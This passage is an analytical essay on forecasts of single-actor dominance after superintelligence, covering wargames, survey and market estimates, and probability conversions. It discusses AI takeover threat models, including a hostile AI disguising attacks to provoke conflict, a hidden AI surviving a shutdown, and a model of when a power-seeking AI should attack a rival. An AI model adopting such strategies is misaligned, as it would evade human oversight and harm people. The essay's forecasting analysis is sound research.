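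The United States would struggle to do both at once, so an AI that disguised its attacks as Chinese could turn its opponents against each other. But the exercise doesn't show whether that would work, because nobody plays China or the AI, and the second turn follows the script whatever the players recommended in the first. The game stops once the players have advised the president, so there is no final balance of power.

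RAND plans to look for trends in each scenario only after running it enough times. Girven says the goal is preparedness rather than prediction. A two-hour meeting suits that goal well because players can discover that they lack a plan for shutting down infected machines, even if no one knows who would eventually win.

### Why a share of games is not a probability

If a single country dominated in 30 of 100 games, 30% would be how often those players reached that ending from that starting position under those rules, not the real chance of it happening.

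The designers choose the starting position, including who is ahead and how fast AI improves. In Intelligence Rising, they made AI progress faster than they expected in reality, partly to keep world politics recognisable until the end of the game, but real progress has been closer to the game's pace than to their forecasts. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, a random draw determines the AI's goals. If the designers made hostile goals twice as likely, more sessions would probably end in an AI takeover, but that increase would not be evidence about real AI.

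Facilitators' own beliefs also affect the results. In Intelligence Rising, they made American attempts to nationalise companies pass extra tests, to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. They then reported that nationalisation was easier in China. This may well be true, but the games aren't evidence for it, because the facilitators built it into their rulings. Facilitators also differed in how they decided such matters.

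The facilitator has to make these rulings quickly. In a comment on *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, a person who had played the AI Futures Project's exercise and a shorter game said the results depended on the facilitator's "quick ad-hoc calls", and wished both games could respond more accurately to creative strategies. A ruling on whether a cyberattack disables a country's missiles could decide who dominates the world in the game, and experts disagree about the answer.

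The players aren't a random sample of future decision-makers either. At least 39 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games included people who worked in AI or its governance, or were training to. All the conference games took place at events of the effective altruism movement, where many members work on risks from AI. In RAND's four Robot Insurgency runs, 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the other 33 were analysts. Even experienced officials may take risks in a game that they wouldn't take with real cities at stake.

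The AI is the most important player in these games, but it may also be the least realistic. Adler, who played the AI, admitted that his plans were probably worse than a superintelligence's would be. This could make AI takeovers rarer in games than in reality. A facilitator could cause the opposite error by letting weak plans succeed on the assumption that a superintelligence would have thought of something better.

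People are also likely to publish accounts of memorable sessions, such as one where a hidden AI survives a worldwide shutdown, more often than accounts of long negotiations that end in an unclear compromise. The games and the scenarios don't confirm each other independently, because wargames shaped *AI 2027* and later players started from the world it describes.

### What games can show

Games are more useful for finding steps missing from a forecast than for estimating its final number. Someone who estimates the chance of dominance by multiplying the chance of a long lead by the chance that such a lead is decisive may forget that a rival can steal the model or attack before the leader is ready. Intelligence Rising players did both repeatedly, which is a reason to include these steps, but the forecaster still has to decide how likely each one is.

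Players also discover where their plans depend on someone else's agreement. The Chinese pause failed, for example, because China's caution wasn't enough without something to offer the United States. One session can't establish that a Chinese-led pause would fail, but anyone expecting one should explain what China would offer.

Intelligence Rising's facilitators thought players became more willing to consider very large changes from AI, and more humble about plans that other teams could ruin. The facilitators themselves grew more worried about a war over AI. These changes may help people prepare, but if someone revises an estimate after a vivid game, the new estimate isn't independent evidence that the game was realistic.

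An organiser could answer narrower questions by running the game many times. They could keep the rules and roles the same, give the leader a two-month lead in half the games and a two-year lead in the other half, and record who held power at the end. The difference in how often the leader dominated would show how much the length of the lead mattered under those rules. The AI Futures Project hopes that millions of people will eventually play its online version, with language models in the other roles. That would produce enough endings for such a comparison, but the results would depend partly on how the language models played presidents and generals.

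## Comparing estimates that rest on different conditions

The main estimates of AI dominance run from less than 1% to 75%, but nearly every one is for a different event and rests on a different condition. Simple arithmetic can put some of them on a common basis. The survey in the table is Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. Respondents could skip scenarios, so at most 75 people answered about each one.

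| Source | Event | Condition | Date | Method | Sample | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthis | One superintelligence outgrows every single government before a second exists | None | March 2026 | Personal estimate | 1 | 75% |
| Manifold | The same | None | December 2025 | Play-money market | 18 | 64% |
| Metaculus | One AI system produces over half of world output within five years of transformative AI | None (no transformative AI counts as a No) | November 2025 | Median forecast | 59 | 33% |
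| Kokotajlo | One project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage | Slow takeoff | 2019, main argument since withdrawn | Personal estimate | 1 | 30% or more |
| *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* | One country gains such an advantage and uses it, without a catastrophe | Somebody builds superintelligence | Undated | Personal estimate | 1 | 17% |
| *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* | A single hostile AI is the cause | AI has led to an existential catastrophe | August 2020 | Median survey answer | Up to 75 | 10–12.5% |
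| Metaculus | One AI company dominates the world economy five years after AGI | AGI arrives and doesn't cause extinction | June 2026 | Median forecast | 78 | 5% |
| Hanson | A secret, sudden advance produces a hostile AI that takes over | None | 2023 | Personal estimate | 1 | Much less than 1% |

Only Anthis and the Manifold traders answered the same question under the same condition, and Anthis was one of those traders.

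Some of the numbers can't be converted for comparison. Hanson gave one figure for a scenario with six requirements, so readers can't calculate the probability without the requirements that a dominant company wouldn't need. Emerj's 21% for a united AI and CFR's 46% for concentration are shares of respondents, not probabilities.

Kokotajlo's 30% lacks a partner. It assumes a slow takeoff, and he published no matching figure for a fast one. Suppose he had given a 90% chance of a decisive advantage in a fast takeoff. If he thought a slow takeoff 60% likely, his overall figure would have been

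0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.54.

If he thought it 90% likely, the overall figure would have been 36%.

### Counting catastrophes as dominance

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* includes enough numbers to answer four questions about dominance. Its author estimates a 2/3 chance that the leading project tries for a unipolar outcome, and a 1/4 chance that such an attempt avoids catastrophe. He or she gives a 1/3 chance that the project tries for a multipolar outcome, and a 3/4 chance that such an attempt avoids catastrophe.

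| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will the leading project try for dominance? | 2/3 | 67% |
| Will one country dominate without a catastrophe? | 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6 | 17% |
| Will one country dominate, given that there is no catastrophe? | 1/6 ÷ (1/6 + 1/3 × 3/4) | 40% |
| Will one country or one AI dominate, if every catastrophe leaves a single AI in charge? | 1/6 + 7/12 | 75% |

The author's opinion is the same in every row, but someone could make the essay sound moderate by quoting 17% or alarming by quoting 75%.

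The first three answers follow from the author's numbers alone. The fourth needs an extra assumption, which is probably wrong. The author says in a footnote that the AIs left after a catastrophe could settle into a unipolar or a multipolar arrangement, but doesn't estimate how likely each is.

Three of the survey's scenarios involve AI systems taking power from people. Respondents gave a mean probability of 16% to the one with a single hostile AI, 16% to the one with several influence-seeking AIs, and 18% to the one in which AIs pursue easily measured goals. As a rough guide, the single-AI scenario therefore accounts for 32% of the total (16 of 50 percentage points).

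| Share of catastrophes that leave one AI in charge | Chance that one country or one AI dominates |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| 32% | 35% |
| Half | 46% |
| All | 75% |

The survey's respondents and the essay's author may have had different catastrophes in mind, so 35% is only an illustration. But the 75% figure depends on every AI takeover ending with one dominant AI, and neither source supports that.

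Adding a deadline changes the numbers again. The author gives a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives by the end of 2031. If the odds of dominance are the same whenever it arrives, the chance that one country will dominate by about then is half of 17%, or roughly 8%. But the odds may well depend on timing. The author warns that an early arrival would leave little time for an international agreement, which should make attempts at dominance more common and more dangerous.

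### The chance of rule by a single hostile AI

The survey's 10% to 12.5% assumes that AI has already led to a catastrophe. To remove that condition, multiply by the chance of a catastrophe:

P(single hostile AI) = P(catastrophe) × P(single hostile AI, given catastrophe).

Estimates of the first factor vary much more than those of the second. In a large survey by AI Impacts, the median machine learning researcher seemed to put the chance of extinction from human-level AI at 5% to 10%. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's own respondents gave an AI catastrophe a median probability of 10% and a mean of 23%. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gives 58%. The table combines these figures with the survey's lower quartile, the top of its median range and its upper quartile.

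| Chance of an AI catastrophe | Single hostile AI is 5% of it | 12.5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 2% |
| 23% | 1.2% | 2.9% | 4.6% |
| 58% | 2.9% | 7.3% | 11.6% |

The 10% and 23% rows are the most defensible because the same people answered both questions using the same definition of catastrophe. Their median estimate for a catastrophe within 50 years was 5%, and using that figure would halve the results in the 10% row.

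Even these rows are approximate, because people who expect a catastrophe may also be the ones who expect a single hostile AI to cause it. Suppose one respondent gives 50% to a catastrophe and 40% to a single AI as its cause, while another gives 2% and 4%. Multiplying each person's two answers gives 20% and 0.08%, which average about 10%. Multiplying the average answers (26% and 22%) gives only 5.7%. Researchers who have the individual responses can avoid this problem by multiplying each person's answers before combining the results.

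None of these figures estimate the chance that a company or country will dominate, because the survey had no separate scenario for human rulers. The table also leaves out control by a single friendly AI. It therefore covers only part of the total probability of single-actor control, and the rest can't be calculated by multiplying its figures.

The survey's median respondent gave the three scenarios in which AI takes power a combined 50% chance, given that a catastrophe occurs. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the chance of rule by a single AI is at most 5%, and it would reach 5% only if all those scenarios ended with one AI in control.

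### How often first place would have to lead to dominance

A company's chance of dominating by being first is its chance of building AGI first, multiplied by the probability that it then gains and uses a decisive advantage. If that second probability is the same for every company, the total across companies equals it, because their chances of being first sum to 100%. Metaculus's 5% would then mean that the first company to build AGI has a 5% chance of dominating.

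Only some companies may be able to turn first place into dominance, for example because the others depend on rivals for chips and datacentres. In that case, the required chance is higher. The next table uses Metaculus's June 2026 forecast of which company will build AGI first.

| Who could dominate by being first | Chance that one of them is first | Chance of dominance needed to reach 5% overall | Needed to reach 33% overall |
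|---|---|---|---|
| Any developer | 100% | 5% | 33% |
| Alphabet, Anthropic or OpenAI | 81% | 6% | 41% |
| Alphabet alone | 33% | 15% | Almost 100% |

A forecaster who believed that only Alphabet had the resources to dominate could still accept the 5% estimate fairly easily, but to accept 33% they would also have to think that Alphabet was certain to dominate if it came first.

The 33% estimate needs more care because it concerns one AI system's share of world output, regardless of who controls the system. For the forecaster described earlier, who gives transformative AI a 60% chance, it also corresponds to a 55% chance if transformative AI arrives. Alphabet's 33% chance of being first is too small to account for that 55% alone, so other developers would also have to be capable of producing such a system.

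Which company looks most likely to dominate depends on the source used for the first factor, each company's chance of being first. If being first brings a 5% chance of dominance, Metaculus forecasts from June 2026 imply a 1.7% chance of dominance for Alphabet and 1.1% for OpenAI. Manifold's November 2025 prices for revealing AGI first imply 1.5% for OpenAI and 1.2% for Google. The total across all developers is about 5% with either source.

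The calculation also leaves out the chance that a latecomer dominates, by buying the developer that finished first or stealing its model. If that chance is 2%, the chance that a developer finishes first and then dominates only has to be 3% to bring the total to Metaculus's 5%.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues for a much higher chance that the leader will dominate, at least if countries don't coordinate. In its view, access to AI overwhelmingly determines who has power. It expects that once AI has automated the main bottlenecks in AI research, the best AI will produce the fastest improvements, so the leader's advantage "can only grow" until it is decisive.

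The leader's relative advantage grows only if its AI improves at a faster rate than its rival's. Suppose the leader's AI scores 200 on a capability scale, its rival's scores 100, and both scores double every three months. After six months the scores are 800 and 400. The gap in points is four times as large, but the leader's AI is still only twice as capable. If the leader's score doubles every two months instead, it reaches 1,600, four times its rival's. The argument holds only if the leader keeps improving at a faster rate, without interruption by a theft, an attack or a chip shortage. AI theft and sabotage were common in Intelligence Rising, so a chance close to 100% looks too high even for someone who accepts the basic mechanism.

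### Adjusting for the speed of takeoff

Any overall estimate of a unipolar outcome is an average of the estimates for a faster and a slower takeoff, weighted by how likely each takeoff is:

P(unipolar) = P(faster) × P(unipolar, given faster) + P(slower) × P(unipolar, given slower).

Anthis gives 75% to a unipolar takeoff and 70% to a takeoff slower than the midpoint of the debate in 2021. He hasn't published the two conditional estimates, but the formula limits them. Even if a faster takeoff were certain to be unipolar, it could contribute only 30 of his 75 points. The slower takeoff must supply the other 45:

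P(unipolar, given slower) ≥ (0.75 − 0.30) ÷ 0.70 ≈ 64%.

If he also agrees with Bostrom that a faster takeoff favours a single winner, his estimate for a slower takeoff must be between 64% and 75%. If it were above 75%, both estimates would be higher than their own average.

This number is more comparable to Kokotajlo's 30% than Anthis's headline figure is, because it also assumes a slower takeoff. The gap narrows from 45 points to at least 34. Some of the remaining gap exists because the estimates are for different events. Kokotajlo had in mind the ability to dominate the whole world, while Anthis requires only more power than any single government.

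Takeoff speed probably can't explain the difference between Anthis and Christiano. Christiano put about 30% on a fast takeoff, and Anthis leaves the same share for the faster side, although they define it differently. Christiano's scepticism about a small group outcompeting everyone else must therefore come mainly from what he expects to happen at a given speed.

Anthis's "slower" takeoff may still take less than a year, which would make a single winner easier to imagine than if it took ten years. His list and changelog conflict over whether his figure for the gap between AGI and superintelligence, which he lowered from 77% to 67% in March 2026, is for less than a year or at least a year. He lowered it because the first AGI might need more than 1% of humanity's computing power just to think at human speed. That points to a longer gap, so the 67% is probably for a gap of less than a year.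 Together with his 70% for a slower takeoff, that would mean at least a 37% chance that takeoff is on the slower side but still goes from AGI to superintelligence within a year.

### A model of attack, defence and lag

All the conversions are missing the same number, the chance that a lead becomes dominance. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model one version of this step. Their "polarity problem" is the question of whether one or several superintelligences will shape the future, and they assume that at least one AI plans strategically and seeks power.

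In their simplest model, the first such AI tries to disable the second before the second can protect itself. Four lengths of time matter:

- *T*, the takeoff time, in which an AI becomes free to act and able to attack or defend;
- *A*, the time the first AI then needs to plan and carry out an attack;
- *D*, the time the second AI needs to set up a defence;
- *L*, the second AI's lag.

The first AI can attack at time *T* + *A*. The second is safe from time *L* + *T* + *D*. The first wins if

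*T* + *A* < *L* + *T* + *D*, or simply *A* < *L* + *D*.

Suppose an attack takes 40 days and a defence takes ten. If the second AI lags the first by 60 days, its defence is ready 70 days after the first AI's takeoff ends, which is 30 days too late. If it lags by 20 days, its defence is ready after 30 days and it survives.

A second AI that starts three months after the first therefore survives only if an attack takes at least three months longer than a defence.

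The formula's result does not depend on takeoff time, which contradicts Bostrom. He imagined a project with a six-month lead and a one-year takeoff, in which progress is slow for nine months and then very fast for three. The leader becomes strongly superintelligent three months before its rival reaches the fast phase, and Bostrom thought this would be decisive. In the simple model, this gap in capability makes no difference, because a completed defence works however capable the attacker is. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that takeoff time would matter if the result depended on the two sides' relative abilities.

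If it is right to ignore takeoff, Anthis's conditional estimates should both be 75%, unless fast takeoffs also come with quicker attacks. Bostrom's assumption seems more realistic for a war in which new weapons can defeat old defences. The simple model is better suited to computer security, where a flaw stays fixed once it is patched.

#### From time to probability

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest two ways to get a probability from the model. The simpler way is to estimate how likely each of the six possible orders of the three times is. The first AI always wins if the lag or the defence takes longer than the attack. In their example, someone expects a lag of months, attacks and defences that take days, and defences about twice as quick as attacks. This person gives 92% to the four orders in which the first AI is sure to win. In the other 8%, the first AI may or may not win, because the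 lag and the defence together may take longer than the attack even if neither does alone. This person's estimate for the chance of a single winner is therefore between 92% and 100%.

The other method gives each time an average and a standard deviation, which measures how uncertain that time is. The first two rows below are from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, and their values can be in any unit of time. The last two use invented values in months, with much more uncertainty about attack and defence.

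| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Chance that the first AI wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | Almost 100% |
| 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | 0.3% |
| 3 ± 1 | 12 ± 6 | 6 ± 3 | 33% |
| 12 ± 1 | 12 ± 6 | 6 ± 3 | 81% |

The extreme results in the first two rows come from the small standard deviations. Nobody has seen one superintelligence attack another, so nobody can know to within a few days how long an attack would take. With larger, more realistic standard deviations, lengthening the lead from three months to 12 raises the chance from 33% to 81%.

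People who picture different kinds of attack will use very different numbers. If the attack is a hack that takes days, a three-month lead is more than enough. If it requires factories full of robots and missile interceptors, the leader might need two years to prepare it. A rival that is three months behind and needs one year to prepare its defense would then be safe nine months before the attack was ready.

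Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards a single winner, partly because of evidence from computer security. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each find one. The defender has only a 1% chance of having fixed the flaw the attacker found, so attack is far easier at this level of effort. If the defender finds 90 of the flaws, it stops nine attacks out of ten. So defence may have the advantage when both sides invest heavily, as two superintelligences presumably would.

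#### Reasons not to attack

An AI that could win might still choose not to attack. In a fuller version of the model, the leader compares the value of winning, failing and leaving its rival alone. If winning is worth 100, failing 40 and leaving the rival alone 60, the leader should attack when its chance of success is above one third. If failure would bring ruinous retaliation, worth −100, it should attack only when that chance is above 80%. If failure would leave it no worse off than leaving the rival alone, any chance of success is enough.

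More rivals also make a single winner less likely. If the leader has an 80% chance of beating each of four rivals, and the results are independent, its chance of beating them all is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The leader would also have to divide its resources among the attacks. But one hack might work on every rival at once, in which case the leader's chance of beating all four would be only slightly lower than its chance of beating one.

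Doubt about who is ahead has a similar effect. Suppose the lag is six months, an attack takes four months and a defence takes two. An AI that is ahead wins, because its attack is ready four months after its takeoff and its rival's defence is ready only after eight. If it is behind, its attack comes ten months after the leader's takeoff, when the leader could have had a defence for eight months. An AI that estimates a 50% chance of being ahead therefore has at most a 50% chance of winning, and it has no defence of its own while it prepares its attack. AIs may therefore be more cautious when companies keep their best models secret.

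The model assumes that the AIs fight instead of making a deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this with the political scientist James Fearon's work on why rational states go to war. A deal can fail if each side has a reason to lie about its strength, or if neither can trust the other to keep its word. A leader that accepted concessions today would have just as much to gain from attacking tomorrow. One reader of the draft replied that AIs might be able to make agreements they can't break. Two AIs bound by such an agreement would act as one, so a forecaster would have to decide whether to count them as one power or two. The treaties at the end of the *AI 2027* scenarios raise the same question.

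#### Applying it to countries

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein didn't design the model for human rivals. They think a conflict between AIs and humanity would be closer to a conventional war, and that a human side has no obvious takeoff or lag.

A race between countries also has a lag, but a nuclear-armed rival already has a defence before the race begins. The leader would have to undo that defence, which the simple model rules out by treating a completed defence as permanent. Applied literally, the model would give the leader no chance against China, Russia or the United States. To fit countries, *D* would have to be the time a rival needs to keep its deterrent working against new weapons, and *A* the time the leader needs to build those weapons. Aschenbrenner would expect the leader to win that contest. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would expect the rival to attack the leader's datacentres first.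 The second AI rarely has that option in the model, because its attack succeeds only if a defence takes longer than the lag and the attack combined.

### What still differs after conversion

Assuming that humanity avoids the worst outcomes makes some of the estimates easier to compare:

| Source | Event | Condition | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthis | One superintelligence outgrows every government | No extinction | At least 64% |
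| *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* | One country dominates | No catastrophe | 40% |
| Metaculus | One company dominates the economy | AGI, no extinction | 5% |

The first row uses another number from Anthis's list, his 70% chance that AGI won't lead to the extinction of human society. At least 45 points of his 75% must fall in futures without that extinction (75 + 70 − 100), and 45 out of 70 is about 64%. If *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* reaches 75% at all, 58 of those points are catastrophes, so its 75% would describe a very different expectation from his.

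The three rows still don't prove that anyone disagrees. The 5% is about companies and the 40% about countries, so one person could hold both. Anthis's 64% could include a superintelligence that several governments run together, which the essay would call multipolar. If every multipolar future in the essay had such an AI, the essay's estimates would be compatible with a 100% chance of a single superintelligence, given no catastrophe. The conditions also don't match exactly. Anthis mentions a future in which a society of digital minds serves one person's goals. Human society wouldn't be extinct, but most people would have lost their power, which the essay might count as a catastrophe.

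The clearest evidence of disagreement comes from people who answered the same question. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts once ran from 17% to 74% for a single AI producing most of the world's output, and from 1% to 14% for company dominance. The survey's answers on a single hostile AI were just as scattered. Some people may have read the wording differently, but everyone answering a given question had the same event, conditions and deadline, so no conversion can reconcile their answers.

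### Why an average would mislead

The numeric estimates in the opening table, leaving out Hanson's, average about 34% if the survey counts as 11%. That average isn't the probability of any outcome, because it mixes a company's share of the economy with a hostile AI's role in a catastrophe. It also counts Anthis twice, once in his own row and again through his bet on Manifold.

Even when forecasters have the same event in mind, averaging each part of their estimates separately can produce an overall figure that none of them believes. Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 10% chance of dominance if it arrives, while another gives 10% and 90%. Both put the overall chance of dominance at 9%. But each part averages 50%, and multiplying the two averages gives 25%.

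Pooling estimates makes more sense when many people answer one clear question, though the result still depends on the method. In an early reading of the company question on Metaculus, the mean was twice the median. A third method converts each probability to odds, takes the geometric mean of the odds and converts the result back to a probability. For three people who answer 1%, 10% and 60%, the mean is 24%, the median is 10% and the third method gives 11%.

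The mean gives a confident minority more influence than the median does, which is sensible if that minority may know something. The median protects against careless or extreme answers, but it would be the same if the third person had said 11% instead of 60%. Nobody has a track record of forecasting superintelligence, so there is no good way to tell which method would be more accurate here, and it is better to publish the whole distribution.

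### A question that would make estimates comparable

Most of the conversions would be unnecessary if forecasters divided 100% among a complete set of outcomes on a fixed date. One possible wording is:

> What is the probability that each of these will describe the world on 1 January 2051? The probabilities should add up to 100%. An actor "dominates" if, throughout the previous five years, it could stop any other actor from building advanced AI or using military force, and no coalition of the others could have prevented this.

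The options should separate the cases that existing questions combine. The numbers are one imaginary forecaster's answers.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence doesn't exist | 30% |
| A company dominates | 3% |
| One country's government dominates | 7% |
| A joint body of several countries or companies dominates | 10% |
| One AI that people don't control dominates | 15% |
| Superintelligence exists, nobody dominates, and people still hold power | 25% |
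| Superintelligence exists, nobody dominates, and people have lost power or died out | 10% |

The rules would need a definition of superintelligence and a way to classify shared control. If a company and a government rule together, for example, the answer could depend on which of them can remove the other's leaders. A panel of judges would settle the question, with a procedure for replacing them. The LEAP error showed that forecasters should give the probability of each outcome, not the share of judges who will choose it. The five-year requirement excludes brief advantages, but it also excludes an actor that takes over in 2048, so organisers should repeat the question with later dates.

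The imaginary forecaster's answers yield several figures that people now publish separately. The chance that a company or country dominates is 10%. Given superintelligence, that chance is 14% (10 ÷ 70), and if people also keep power, it is 22% (10 ÷ 45). Given superintelligence, the chance of any single ruler, including a joint body or an AI, is 50% (35 ÷ 70).
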